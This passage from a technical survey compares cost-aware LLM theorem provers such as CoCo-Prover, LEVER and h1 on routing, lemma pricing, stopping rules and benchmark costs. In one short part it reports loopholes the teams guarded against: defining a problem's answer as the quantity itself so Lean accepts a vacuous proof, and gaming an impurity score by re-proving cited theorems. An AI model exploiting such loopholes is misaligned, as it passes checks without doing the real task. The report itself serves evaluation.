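- a planner, which proposes helper lemmas;
- a reviewer, which works out why an attempt failed.

The router also sets the reasoning effort and the number of correction rounds for each call. If the proof writer uses up its rounds, the system keeps the partial proof and the router decides again how to handle the goal. The reviewer looks for a counterexample to the goal and, if it finds none, compares the compute it expects the current route to need with what another route would need. When the system abandons a route, it discards only the work that depended on that route, whereas the ETH Zurich agent discards the whole breakdown.

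The router's starting rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost for all the remaining work, among actions that leave the theorem equally provable. Suppose two goals need the same missing fact. Proving each goal directly costs $5, while proving the fact as a helper lemma costs $6, after which both goals follow at no further cost. A router that compares costs one goal at a time would choose the two direct proofs and spend $10 instead of $6.

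One test problem is to prove that a program correctly writes the numbers from 0 to n with spaces between them. CoCo-Prover found a proof for $2.36, using seven planning calls at high reasoning effort and eleven proof-writing calls at low effort. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the same language model, found a similar proof for $8.67, most of which went to rereading its growing transcript.

On 30 problems, replacing the router's choices with a fixed order of specialists raised the cost by 39.9 percent and produced one fewer proof. Repeated runs of the full system differed by much less. With GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover cost 1.3 to 30.9 percent less than Humanize, the strongest competing prover, depending on the benchmark.

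The comparison with Humanize covers only problems that both systems solved because, as Yao and colleagues explain, a method that gives up early looks cheap on the problems it fails. This is a fair way to compare the cost of proofs, but it leaves out the runs where the decision to give up matters most. CoCo-Prover doesn't really decide when to abandon a whole problem. It keeps working until it has a proof, has no permitted action left, or reaches an outside limit, which was $30 and five hours for most problems. Its router has no access to the spending limit.

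### Scouting before proving

A system can also reject a route before trying it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a team of agents that wrote a Lean proof of a central theorem about matrix-product states, a compact way to describe a chain of quantum particles. Mathlib lacked much of the supporting mathematics, so the work a route required depended heavily on which results it already contained. In one special case, the agents chose an unusual algebraic proof because Mathlib already had the ring theory for it.

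In what the team calls *scout-then-prove*, a scout agent running on a cheap model first searches Mathlib for the results that a route would need and writes a memo with their exact statements. An orchestrator, which assigns the work, reads the memo and judges whether the route is feasible. If it is, the orchestrator calls a more expensive proof-writing agent and gives it the memo, so the search also helps with the proof.

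A scout call cost about $4 on average and a proof-writing call about $8, so each scout call has to prevent half a proof-writing call on average to pay for itself. Of the project's total cost of $20,206, scouting accounted for $1,043 and proof writing for $7,545. Scouting was therefore worth its cost if proof writing would have cost at least 14 percent more without it. That seems likely, since Lu and colleagues found that locating the right Mathlib lemma often saved the most effort, but they don't compare these results with proofs attempted without a scout.

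They also write that the orchestrator developed its working patterns without a hint. But its published prompt includes an instruction to always search Mathlib before delegating proof work, so the agents didn't work out for themselves that a check that takes little compute should come first. The agents decided when to abandon a failed approach, although the human supervisor sometimes steered the orchestrator away from unproductive routes.

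### The proofs that early stopping hides

When a router abandons a proof attempt early, its record doesn't show whether the attempt would have succeeded. Suppose 100 lemmas produce repetitive errors in their first two attempts, and 20 of them would yield a proof within 20 more attempts. A router that stops on all 100 records no proofs. If its developers retrain it on that record and count the abandoned lemmas as unprovable, it will learn to stop on every such lemma. More data of the same kind won't correct the mistake. The opposite mistake, continuing too long, tends to correct itself because the failed attempts are recorded.

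Leaving the abandoned lemmas out of the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining records of later attempts would come only from lemmas that looked promising and would overstate the chances of proving the others.

One remedy is to keep attempting a random sample of the lemmas that the router would drop. If the solver gave five of the 100 lemmas 20 more attempts each, it would find one proof on average but have about a one-in-three chance of finding none. A reliable estimate needs a larger sample, and most of the extra compute would go to lemmas that the router was right to drop.

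Rögnvaldsson and colleagues avoid the bias by collecting the data before the router makes decisions. Their training runs continue until the first proof or the end of a fixed budget. For the test, they generated 64 attempts at every target in advance and replayed them in random order to see which proofs the router would have missed by stopping. Even so, if each attempt has a 1 percent chance of proving a target, all 64 will fail 53 percent of the time, and the target will then look impossible to prove.

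This method uses a lot of the compute that the router is meant to save. The team estimates that its runs on the 85 problems took 1,600 to 2,000 GPU-hours. That much compute is justified if the router is then used on many more problems. A new prover would probably need new records, though, because its failures may look different. If the developers instead retrained the router on its own decisions, the bias would return.

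CoCo-Prover is more exposed to this bias because its router revises its rules based on the results of its own choices. If the proof writer fails a few times on some kind of goal, the router may stop sending it such goals and never learn that a larger budget would have worked. The harm should be limited, since the published algorithm starts each run with the original rules. In their theory, Yao and colleagues also count the value lost when a run reaches its spending limit, so cutting off a run in a state worth 0.9 is a loss of 0.9. But observing that loss would require continuing the run, and the system has no step that continues a random sample of runs past the limit.

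Scout-then-prove has the same gap, because the proof writer doesn't try the routes that the orchestrator rejects. The agents' shared memory also lists failed approaches so that later agents won't repeat them. An entry that records only a missing library result can go out of date, unlike one with a counterexample, which permanently rules out a false statement. Mathlib later added completely positive maps, one of the notions that the agents had needed to build themselves, so a route that a scout would once have called too much work may now take little work.

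## LEVER: putting a price on each lemma before proving it

In scout-then-prove, an orchestrator reads a memo and judges whether a route is feasible. LEVER, a prover from Columbia University, instead estimates in dollars what each lemma will cost to prove before trying it, and works on the plan with the lowest total. Jain and colleagues published the system in October 2026, and it is the most explicit published case of proof search that minimizes spending. In the main test, LEVER solved more problems than a strong rival at a third lower cost, although the price estimates may explain only a small part of that advantage.

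### Goals, plans and two equations

LEVER stores its work in an *AND/OR graph*. Goals are OR nodes, because a goal needs only one plan that works. Plans are AND nodes, because a plan needs a proof of every one of its subgoals. Costs pass upward through the graph by two equations:

V(goal) = the minimum, over its plans, of [c(plan) + V(plan)]

V(plan) = the sum, over its subgoals, of V(subgoal)

Here V is the compute needed to finish a goal or plan, and c(plan) is the compute needed to write the plan. V is 0 for a plan with no open subgoals and ∞ for a false goal, so a single false lemma rules out every plan that needs it.

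For example, the case split for n(n + 1) in the first section might cost $0.02 to write and leave two lemmas priced at $0.04 and $0.05, for a total of $0.11. A plan by induction might cost $0.02 and leave one lemma priced at $0.12, for a total of $0.14. The theorem's V is then $0.11, and LEVER works on the case split. If the odd case turned out to be harder than expected and its price rose from $0.05 to $0.09, the case split would total $0.15 and LEVER would switch to induction.

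The equations are much older than language models. Martelli and Montanari (1973), in *Additive AND/OR Graphs*, gave two methods that find the lowest-cost solution of such a graph whenever a solution exists. *Retro* (2020) describes a planner for chemical synthesis in which molecules are the goals and reactions are the plans, and a neural network trained on past syntheses estimates the remaining cost. In theorem proving with a language model, the graph is never complete, because a model asked twice for a plan will usually write two different plans, and another request might always produce one with a lower cost.

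### A decision problem in which giving up is never right

Jain and colleagues state the search as a sequence of decisions:

- The *state* is the graph so far, including which goals have proofs and what everything has cost.
- The *actions* are to expand one or more goals, by asking the model for a proof or a plan, or to STOP.
- The *transition* adds the new plans and subgoals to the graph, and is partly random.
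- The *reward* for each step is minus the money spent on it. At the end the search also receives −V(theorem), or −∞ if it has no proof.

Maximizing the total reward means minimizing total spending plus V(theorem). At the end, V(theorem) can include a penalty for features of the finished proof, such as its length. LEVER compares only future costs.

This follows rational metareasoning, except that R, the worth of a proof in pR − c, is in effect infinite because failure scores −∞. No expense is therefore too great, and LEVER can choose STOP because the proof is good enough, but not because the theorem has cost too much. Yao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LEVER, define the problem differently for CoCo-Prover. They score a solved task as 1 minus a charge for the money spent and give stopping a value of 0, so abandoning an expensive task can be the best choice. In LEVER, a person makes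 that decision by setting a spending cap.

### Selecting, expanding and updating

A planner first writes an informal proof of the theorem, at a cost of at most $0.20. LEVER then repeats three steps:

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the theorem and follows the cheapest plan down to its open goals. Every goal also has an extra option, a fresh plan that nobody has written yet, with an estimated price. If that option is cheap enough, the program selects the goal for a new plan, which Jain and colleagues call a *redraw*.
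2. *Expansion.* A language model works on each selected goal in its own conversation, with Lean and a search tool for Mathlib. It either proves the goal or writes a plan that leaves the larger lemmas open. Lean checks the plan, and the value function prices each new lemma.
3. *Updating.* The new costs pass up through the two equations and correct the estimates for fresh plans along the way.

LEVER runs up to 25 expansions at once. This is faster, but it loses the compute savings from testing the riskiest lemma first. If one of five lemmas turns out to be false, LEVER may already have spent compute trying to prove the other four.

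LEVER's value function is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same language model that writes the proofs. It reads a lemma's Lean statement and 40 examples with known costs, then picks one of seven price ranges, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. These calls account for less than 1 percent of total spending. On 64 goals from problems outside the examples, it picked the right range 34 percent of the time and came within one range 75 percent of the time. On average, it underestimated costs by a factor of 1.53. Every lemma in the top range is priced at $0.72, even if proving it would cost $60.

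LEVER corrects these predictions as it spends. If V₀ is the prediction for a goal and v₁ to vₖ are the costs of the k plans drawn for it so far, the estimate for a fresh plan is

exp[(n log V₀ + log v₁ + … + log vₖ) / (n + k)]

where n is the number of draws that the prediction counts for. Suppose n is 1, the prediction for a lemma was $0.10, and the first plan turns out to cost $0.40. The new estimate is the geometric mean of the two, or $0.20.

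A fresh plan must also beat the current one by a margin, because small differences between noisy estimates are unreliable. For money the margin is a factor of 1.85, so LEVER draws a new plan only if the current one has more than 1.85 × $0.20, or $0.37, still to pay. It therefore replaces a $0.40 plan before any money is spent, but keeps it once $0.10 has been spent. If a second plan also comes to $0.40, the estimate rises to $0.25 and the threshold to $0.47, so LEVER does not draw a third. An attempt that fails outright has no cost to average in, so LEVER multiplies the estimate by 1.85 instead.

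The margin comes from an experiment that drew six plans for each of 162 goals. The factor of 1.85 is one standard deviation of the compute a plan needs, measured on a logarithmic scale. It also happens to be large enough to absorb the average bias of 1.53, which would otherwise make untried plans look better than plans LEVER has started working on. Because the margin grows with the variation between plans, LEVER treats variation only as a reason for caution. Under Weitzman's rule for closed boxes, more variation makes a box more attractive, because a searcher who can keep the old plan loses only the compute used to draw the new one if the new one is worse.

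Jain and colleagues illustrate a redraw with a 1972 Putnam problem, which is to find every function on the interval from 0 to 1 that preserves a certain kind of average limit. The value function prices the theorem at $0.72. The first plan leaves three lemmas priced at $1.54 in total, which is more than 1.85 times the theorem's price, so LEVER drops the plan without trying any of them. The second plan leaves two lemmas priced at $0.91, and LEVER keeps it and proves both. The whole run costs $1.75.

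The example is less persuasive than it looks. The value function can't give a price above $0.72, so the theorem's price may show only that the theorem is hard. The run also cost more than the $1.54 predicted for the rejected lemmas, and nobody tried those lemmas, so their actual cost is unknown. The rejection also depends on treating $1.54 as just another prediction, not as a cost to learn from. With n = 1, averaging it in would have raised the estimate for a fresh plan to $1.05, and LEVER would have kept the first plan.

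The difficulty estimates also give little protection against a lemma that restates the theorem, which is the main failure of AlphaProof Nexus. A good value function would give the restatement the same estimate as the theorem, and a plan estimated to be as hard as its goal is well within the margin. LEVER instead relies on a prompt instruction that the model's hardest open lemma should be much easier than the goal, and on a rule in the program that any goal five levels below the theorem must be proved directly.

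### The test on 80 problems

The rival was NearAI's open-source agent, which led the PutnamBench leaderboard at the time. It works in one long conversation that holds the whole proof and every message from Lean. Both systems used the same model and could spend up to $3 per problem. An unsolved problem counted as costing $3.

| | Solved | Average cost | Input tokens per problem | Output tokens per problem |
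|---|---|---|---|---|
| NearAI's agent | 80.0% | $1.44 | 42.0 million | 0.36 million |
| LEVER | 96.3% | $0.95 | 17.9 million | 0.62 million |

At these rates, NearAI's agent solved 64 of the 80 problems and LEVER solved 77, a difference unlikely to be due to luck. The failures account for nearly all of the difference in average cost. If each unsolved problem used its full $3 budget, both systems spent about $67 on the problems they solved, and LEVER produced 13 more proofs for that money. The $3 assumption is reasonable for NearAI's agent, since all but one of its 16 failures used the whole budget.

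The choice of problems could favor either side. The team ranked PutnamBench problems by how much NearAI's agent had spent on each in an earlier run, and took ranks 51 to 150. They used 20 of these 100 problems to calibrate LEVER and 80 to test it. NearAI's agent had already solved all of them, so none was out of its reach. But they were chosen because that agent had spent a lot on them, and a different prover would probably find some of them easier. The selection also leaves out the 50 problems on which the agent spent the most, including one that took five and a half days. Abandoning a bad plan early could save the most on those problems.

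The size of the saving depends on how repeated text is priced. Model providers keep recent text in a cache and charge much less for reading it again, here $0.007 per million tokens instead of $0.22. The team priced both systems as if 90 percent of their input came from the cache, but the share was higher for NearAI's long conversation. At the prices actually charged, LEVER cost $0.90 on average and NearAI's agent $1.07, a saving of 16 percent instead of 34. NearAI's agent solved 86.3 percent at those prices, still less than LEVER.

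### Cheaper plans or shorter conversations?

Jain and colleagues attribute the saving to context. NearAI's agent carries the full conversation into every turn, while LEVER works on each lemma in a smaller context. The token counts support this explanation. At the common rate, a million input tokens cost about 2.8 cents, so NearAI's agent spent $1.19 per problem on input and $0.24 on output, while LEVER spent $0.51 on input and $0.41 on output. The entire saving came from input. LEVER produced 74 percent more output than NearAI's agent, though one would expect it to produce less if it had saved money mainly by avoiding bad plans.

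By the team's account, rejections based on predicted cost were also rare, and not every redraw saved money. Rejections may have been rare partly because of the prompt given to the model that writes the plans. The prompt includes a warning that open lemmas are expensive and an instruction to leave open only the hard parts of the proof, so plans with needlessly costly lemmas may seldom reach the value function.

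Experiments with the *h1* prover found similar gains without any prices. The prover periodically compacts its conversation into a summary and restarts from it, and its developers varied how often it did this. With 200 turns between restarts, it solved 60 of 100 Putnam problems and 52 of 100 harder algebra problems. With ten turns, it solved 72 and 65. When it restarted after every turn, it solved only 50 and 39, so the best interval seems to be somewhere between one turn and 200. The models and budgets differed from LEVER's, but *h1* reports that long contexts were cheap to reread and still less productive, which suggests that shorter conversations help a model prove more as well as spend less.

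Splitting up the proof probably helps too. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) compares agent designs on 398 problems from theoretical computer science, allowing each the same number of model calls. Splitting up the proof raised the share of problems solved in a single run from 15.1 to 18.3 percent, and adding a tree search raised it only to 19.3 percent. If LEVER resembles those agents, it benefits more from splitting up the proof than from searching among different ways to split it.

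LEVER also uses prices to decide whether each goal may be split into lemmas. The team found that the model tended to break even simple problems into pieces, so they used the value function to require a direct proof of any goal priced below the fifth of the seven ranges, which starts at about $0.13. This could save a good deal of money, because each needless lemma means another conversation. The estimates can also be less accurate for this purpose, since they only have to separate easy goals from hard ones.

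The paper reports no run with the pricing switched off, so its results don't separate the effect of pricing from the effects of LEVER's other parts. A version that gave every lemma the same price would separate them, and running it on 80 problems would cost about $76, the same as the original run. For now, the best guess is that most of the gain comes from short conversations and from splitting the proof, with some help from the rule about direct proofs. Choosing among rival plans probably adds little on problems of this kind.

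It may add more in a system like CoCo-Prover, whose router saved a good deal by matching specialists to software goals that varied widely in difficulty. LEVER has fewer choices to make because it uses one kind of agent on competition problems.

### Paying for a better proof

LEVER can also minimize something other than money. The user sets a price λ for each unit of some feature of the proof, and the search minimizes

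remaining computing cost + λ × (amount of that feature)

With λ = 0, there is no benefit to continuing once LEVER has a proof, but with a higher λ, it may be worth replacing a lemma that LEVER has already proved.

The team tried two features, length in Lean tokens and *topical impurity*, which is the number of library theorems a proof cites from outside its own theorem's subject. Mathlib's names and folders determine what counts as the same subject. For example, one problem is to count the regions into which n great circles cut a sphere. The proof by NearAI's agent cites 44 outside theorems, from topology, convexity and group actions. LEVER's proof with λ = $0.10 cites eight, mostly from the linear algebra of the planes that contain the circles.

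The user alone sets the price per outside citation, and so decides how much a purer proof is worth. Suppose LEVER has proved a lemma with 20 outside citations, and expects a new proof to cost $0.50 and contain five. At $0.10 per citation, keeping the old proof counts as $2.00 and replacing it as $1.00, so the replacement is worth trying. At $0.01 per citation, keeping it counts as $0.20 and replacing it as $0.55, so LEVER keeps the old proof.

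The team tested this on 20 problems that NearAI's agent had solved, with a cap of $4.50 per problem. They compared LEVER with a second pass in which NearAI's agent rewrote its own finished proof. The table shows average costs per problem, and the rewriting costs include the cost of the first proof.

| | Reduction in outside citations | Cost | Reduction in length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEVER, at the higher of two weights | 42% | $1.85 | 21% | $2.59 |
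| Rewriting a finished proof | 33% | $2.88 | 31% | $1.83 |

Rewriting shortened proofs more than LEVER did and was cheaper, but LEVER was the cheaper way to make proofs purer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this is because a proof can be shortened line by line, whereas removing an outside citation often requires a different argument, which is easier to choose at the start. Asking NearAI's agent for a pure proof in its prompt made its proofs 11 percent less pure.

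LEVER's lead in average purity is uncertain because the effect of rewriting varied widely between problems. The standard deviation was 101 points, so rewriting's average of 33 percent is uncertain by about 23 points. In one case, rewriting increased the outside citations from 29 to 132. LEVER's results varied less, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Its lower cost and greater consistency are therefore better established than its lead in average purity.

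Comparing the two weights gives the clearest evidence that prices can steer the search, because those runs had the same budget and rules. Raising the price of an outside citation from $0.01 to $0.10 increased the reduction in citations from 15 to 42 percent. Raising the price of length tenfold increased the reduction in length from 5 to 21 percent. The purest proofs were 10 percent longer than those of NearAI's agent, while the shortest were also 18 percent purer, probably because cutting text also removes some citations.

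However, the purity runs don't use a separate forecast for each lemma. At first the team predicted zero outside citations for every open goal, because any goal might have a proof with none. An untried plan then always looked purer than a finished one, so LEVER kept redrawing its plans and its graphs grew huge. The team fixed this by predicting four citations for every goal. LEVER therefore steers toward purity by counting the outside citations in proofs it has already found and replacing the worst proofs. For proof length, the team cut the model's predictions to a fifth of their original value, which encourages the search to keep looking for shorter proofs and may help explain why it spent so much on them.

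A prover could lower its impurity score by re-proving an outside theorem as its own lemma instead of citing it. When the team checked for this by counting every lemma about another subject as an outside citation, LEVER's gain fell by less than a percentage point.

### When plans share a lemma

LEVER's equations count the work of proving a lemma every time a plan uses it, though a prover needs to prove it only once. Reusing lemmas can matter a lot. When Yao and colleagues removed the planner that proposes shared lemmas from CoCo-Prover, the cost of attempting 30 problems rose by 41.6 percent and three went unsolved.

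Counting each shared lemma once makes the lowest-cost proof much harder to find, because the best plan for one goal then depends on the plans chosen for the others. Sahni showed this in *Computationally Related Problems* (1974) by converting logical formulas into AND/OR graphs. Solving such a graph requires choosing true or false for each of n variables, at a cost of 1 per choice, and satisfying every clause of the formula. A clause adds no cost if it can reuse a choice already made. The lowest total cost is n if some set of choices satisfies the whole formula, and more than n otherwise. A fast method for finding the lowest-cost solution would therefore decide whether any given formula can be satisfied. That makes the problem *NP-hard*, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

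As a shortcut, LEVER charges a shared lemma to the goal whose plan introduced it first and lets every other goal use it free. Suppose goals A and B each have a plan that needs lemma F, priced at $0.60, and a separate plan priced at $0.50. Using F for both would be cheapest, at $0.60 in total. But if A introduced F, LEVER chooses the separate plan for A, because $0.50 is less than $0.60, and chooses F for B, because F is free there. The equations give a total of $0.50, but the chosen plans would cost $1.10, since F must still be proved. Using the two separate plans would cost $1.00.

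Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a shared lemma's price can drop out of the total in this way. The rule keeps ownership the same whichever plan is chosen, which prevents the prices from swinging back and forth. An exact calculation might still be practical on most of LEVER's graphs. Redraws were rare when LEVER minimized money alone, so few goals should have had more than one plan. Ten such goals with two plans each give only 1,024 combinations, which a computer can check in far less time than a language model takes to write one lemma.

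## h1: leaving the choices to the model

In LEVER, a program decides which plan to pursue and which goals the model may split into lemmas. h1, a prover from Meta released in the same month, leaves both decisions to the language model. Skander Moalla and colleagues built it to test whether designed workflows are worth having. They take the question from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the problem. h1 matched or beat several more elaborate provers, usually for less money. People still made some important choices, including when to stop.

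### One file and one loop

A run of *h1* starts from a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be, and repeats three steps:

1. The model edits the file, and Lean reports errors and open goals after every edit. The model can also search Mathlib or test a fragment of code separately. The round ends when the model submits the file or reaches a limit on turns (single responses).
2. A separate program compares the submission with the original statement. It accepts a complete proof or disproof and rejects gaps and new axioms.
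3. If the program rejects the file, another call to a language model condenses the round into a summary of verified progress, failed ideas and useful lemma names. The next round starts from the current file and this summary, without the old conversation.

The loop continues until the checker accepts the file, the money runs out, or Lean keeps crashing. The software has no graph of plans and no ratings. The model can write lemmas and switch approaches mid-run. Agent A of AlphaProof Nexus was a similar loop but had no dedicated tools for searching Mathlib.

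### Against a designed plan

Goedel-Architect, a theorem-proving system from Princeton (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), has a language model write a *blueprint*, a list of lemmas that specifies which earlier lemmas each proof may use. Provers attempt all the lemmas in parallel, and each prover is given only its own lemma and the ones that lemma depends on. A prover that fails must report whether the lemma looks false or just too hard. Another model then revises the blueprint to address the failures, keeping the lemmas already proved, for up to 16 rounds.

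For a 1971 Putnam problem, one blueprint included the lemma that every non-decreasing, integer-valued function with f(mn) = f(m)f(n) is a power of n. The prover disproved it with the function that is always zero. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1 to the lemma and changed the other lemmas that depended on it.

The table compares the two systems on the 672 problems of PutnamBench. Costs are averages over all problems, including those the system failed to solve.

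| System | Model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Architect, one run | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 | $0.44 |
| h1, stopped at the same score | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 508 | $0.46 |
| Goedel-Architect, best of four runs | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 597 | $1.47 |
| h1, full run | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | $1.08 |
| Goedel-Architect, later version | Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 642 | $5.80 |
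| h1, stopped at the same score | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 642 | $6.32 |

Only the middle pair favors h1, by 27 percent, and the comparison isn't exact. Goedel-Architect's four runs started from informal proofs, some of which may have come from the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The $1.08 is also an estimate, because Meta ran the model on its own machines and later calculated how much of the text a provider would have charged at the lower rate for cached input. Overall, the two systems are about even, which is still a poor result for the blueprint because a workflow has to outperform a plain loop to justify the work of designing it.

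In Chung and colleagues' own test, their system looked far better than a simple agent. The agent used the same model with Lean and a Mathlib search tool, and solved 54.5 percent of 200 problems with 32 attempts at each. h1 solved 89 percent of the full set with one attempt at each, and 82 percent with the summaries switched off, though one of its attempts can run much longer. A workflow's advantage over "a simple loop" therefore depends heavily on how good the loop is.

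Despite their differences, both systems get much of their performance from using Lean's errors to revise failed attempts. Goedel-Architect's first blueprints solved only 200 problems, and the rounds of revision accounted for the other 308.

### The problem that needed its own workflow

Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam competition asks which pattern of rises and falls is most common among the orderings of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 3, only 1, 2, 3 rises twice, while both 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 rise and then fall. The patterns that alternate between rises and falls are always the most common.

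*Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prover repeatedly got stuck on the main lemma of problem A5, though it solved the other 11 problems in that competition. The team suspected that the conversation had become too long for the model to stay on one objective. They gave the lemma to a subagent with a fresh context and a hint from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and budgeted about $1,000 for the problem, compared with $50 for most others.

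In h1, GPT-5.2 solved A5 for $81.52 without a special workflow. The saving is uncertain because Liu and colleagues give their $1,000 as a rough allowance, not as a record of spending. The main models also differed, as Numina used Claude Opus 4.5. With that model alone, h1 solved seven of the 12 problems. Numina solved four without its helper models and all 12 with them. GPT-5.2 evidently didn't need the workflow for A5, but the workflow may well have been worthwhile for Opus 4.5.

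h1 was also slower. Its runs on the 12 problems cost $565 and took 9,636 minutes in total, while Numina's took 3,889 minutes within budgets that added up to $1,800. An operator who values time more than money might still prefer Numina.

The best evidence for imposing a plan on the model comes from a benchmark of 23 theorems at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam. With Claude Opus 4.7, *MerLean-Prover*, which splits statements recursively, proved ten of them and h1 proved nine. Only MerLean-Prover proved Burnside's theorem on prime degree, a result about groups. It split the theorem into a tree of 32 parts and finished in just over three hours. h1 failed in eleven attempts, which took 255 hours and cost $6,000 in total.

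Across the whole benchmark, MerLean-Prover's successes cost an average of $118.35 each, and h1's cost $43.92. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 proved 14 theorems, including Burnside's. Moalla and colleagues expect such gaps to keep shrinking as models learn the strategies that workflows now prescribe. This is plausible, but they didn't run MerLean-Prover with GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have helped it just as much.

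### One long attempt or several shorter ones

An operator can use a compute budget on one long attempt or divide it among several independent ones. A long attempt keeps its proved lemmas and its notes on dead ends. Starting again loses both but can escape a bad approach. When several attempts run at once, the rest are cancelled as soon as one succeeds.

Moalla and colleagues tested this on six of the Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. They used the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made 16 attempts at each problem. The table covers the five problems that h1 and both Nexus agents each solved at least once. Its costs are averages over successful searches only.

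| System | Attempts per problem | Solve rate | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 82.5% | $121 |
| Nexus, agent A (plain loop) | 3 | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus, agent D (full system) | 1 | 76% | $317, plus AlphaProof |

The Nexus team hadn't published the cost of its failed searches in this test, so Moalla and colleagues could include the cost of failures only when comparing h1 with itself. A single attempt reached the same 82.5 percent at an average of $138 per problem. Groups of three attempts needed $202 to do at least as well. This comparison is the better test of depth against breadth because the harness stays the same and only how the money is divided changes.

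The result doesn't hold at every budget. If all three attempts run to their full length, h1 solves about 96 percent of these problems, which a single attempt never reached. Parallel attempts can also be cheaper from the start. In an example from the paper, an attempt succeeds after $1 with probability 0.8, succeeds after $100 with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails after $100. One attempt costs $20.80 on average and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Two parallel attempts cost $9.92 on average and succeed 99 percent of the time, because a quick success in either one stops the other before it gets expensive. A single long attempt is better when proofs build up slowly and a new attempt would have to repeat the work.

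h1's higher solve rate than agent D's is mostly due to one problem. The published rates imply that 14 of h1's 80 attempts failed, ten of them on a single problem. This was almost certainly problem 152, which agent D solved in only one run out of ten. On the other four problems, about 94 percent of h1's attempts succeeded, compared with 92.5 percent of agent D's runs.

The order reverses on the sixth problem, Erdős 125, which agent D solved in half of its runs while all 16 of h1's attempts ended in Lean timeouts. With that problem included, h1 solves 68.75 percent with a single attempt and agent D solves 71.7 percent. Moalla and colleagues left it out of the main comparison because a cost per success is undefined without a success, but the omission makes h1 look better. The timeouts make it unclear whether the loop could have found a proof if its connection to Lean had been more reliable.

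Some of h1's successes came very late, including a 1992 Putnam problem that it proved only after 1,123 rounds. Each round starts from the file the previous one left, so a failed round is weaker evidence that a problem is out of reach than a failed attempt in the first section's example, where the attempts are identical. Still, one late success doesn't show how often runs of that length end without a proof.

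### Eight open problems and some faulty statements

All of those Erdős problems were already known to be provable by an AI system. The team also ran h1 on 236 targets that *Formal Conjectures* listed as open. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight, or 3.4 percent. Three are conjectures from the OEIS, two concern graphs, and one concerns the existence of a particular highly entangled quantum state of nine particles with ten levels each. The other two are variants of Erdős problems. One is about the van der Waerden numbers W(k), which also appeared in agent D's sweep, and h1 proved that W(k)/2ᵏ tends to infinity.

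The search also exposed misformalizations, several through short disproofs. The best known affected problem is the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which says that a smooth space with the same broad shape as the four-dimensional sphere must be that sphere. The Lean version left out a standard condition, that any two points lie in regions that don't overlap. Without it, the statement covers spaces that the conjecture was never about, some of which are counterexamples. Both graph conjectures among the eight also had faulty statements, and h1 proved them only after the team corrected the statements.

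Other files let the prover define the answer as part of the problem statement. If a problem asks for the largest possible number of some object, the prover can define the answer as "the largest possible number" and prove that the two are equal. Lean will accept this proof, although it doesn't determine the number. The team fixed the answer in advance where possible and left out the other problems of this kind.

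A persistent loop is good at finding such faults, but h1 has no step to check whether the result is the one a mathematician wanted, so people did that afterward.

### What the harness still decides

Moalla and colleagues let the model make the mathematical decisions but not decide when to stop. They tested what difference this makes with Claude Opus 4.8 on FATE-X, 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral qualifying exam.

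| Harness | Solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with its own tools | 63 |
| Claude Code with h1's prompt and Lean tools | 73 |
| h1 | 83 |

Claude Code can end a session whenever the model considers the work finished or hopeless, whereas h1 starts another round after every rejected proof. h1 solved 30 problems on which Claude Code with its own tools had stopped by itself without a valid proof, in 28 cases leaving a file that the checker rejects. The model could also continue without making progress. On one problem, Claude Code with the Lean tools submitted the same unchanged file 170 times, while h1 changed its file after each of 17 setbacks and then succeeded. The three versions also differ in other ways, such as how they recover from network errors, so the stopping rule doesn't explain all of the last ten problems.

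h1's prompts also encourage persistence. The prover's instructions include "NEVER GIVE UP, AND NEVER CHEAT" and the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. The prover must treat whether a problem is open as irrelevant, and it may attempt a disproof only with real evidence, such as a counterexample it can check in Lean. The model that writes the summaries may record a specific obstacle but must not repeat a claim that the problem is impossible, because the prover would read the claim as established fact in the next round.

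On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. Each attempt was limited to $150. The detailed prompts also explain the tools and the rules for valid proofs, so the encouragement may account for only part of the gain.

People also set how often the model gets a fresh context. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, adding the summaries raised the PutnamBench score from 554 to 598 and cut the average cost from $1.96 to $1.08. Summarizing every ten turns worked better than summarizing every turn or every 200. Summarizing every turn also roughly doubled the cost per solved problem compared with every ten, because the model could reuse almost no cached text.

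Reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before each response, had an even larger effect on cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89 of 100 Putnam problems at low effort, at an average cost of $20.63 per problem, and 99 at high effort, at an average of $5.34. Each high-effort response cost more, but the model needed far fewer of them. A router that judged one call at a time could easily choose low effort and increase the total cost of the proof.

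These experiments can't measure how much compute the ban on giving up uses on problems with no known proof. People had already solved the problems in PutnamBench and FATE-X, and Nexus had proved all six Erdős problems in the prompt test. On the 236 open targets, the same rule kept h1 working on 228 problems that it never settled. Failures can account for most of the spending even on PutnamBench, where Goedel-Architect's single run spent nearly two-thirds of its $294 total on the 164 problems it didn't solve.

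h1's prompt also tells the model that compute is "effectively unlimited", although every run has a cap. This may prevent premature surrender, but it also means that the model can't weigh the value of another round against its price. The agent in *OEIS Open*, another simple loop, has a tool that reports how much time and how many tokens remain. h1 therefore tests whether a model can choose its own route to a proof. It doesn't test whether a model can judge what a proof is worth pursuing for, because the harness takes that question away from it.

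### How to decide between h1 and LEVER

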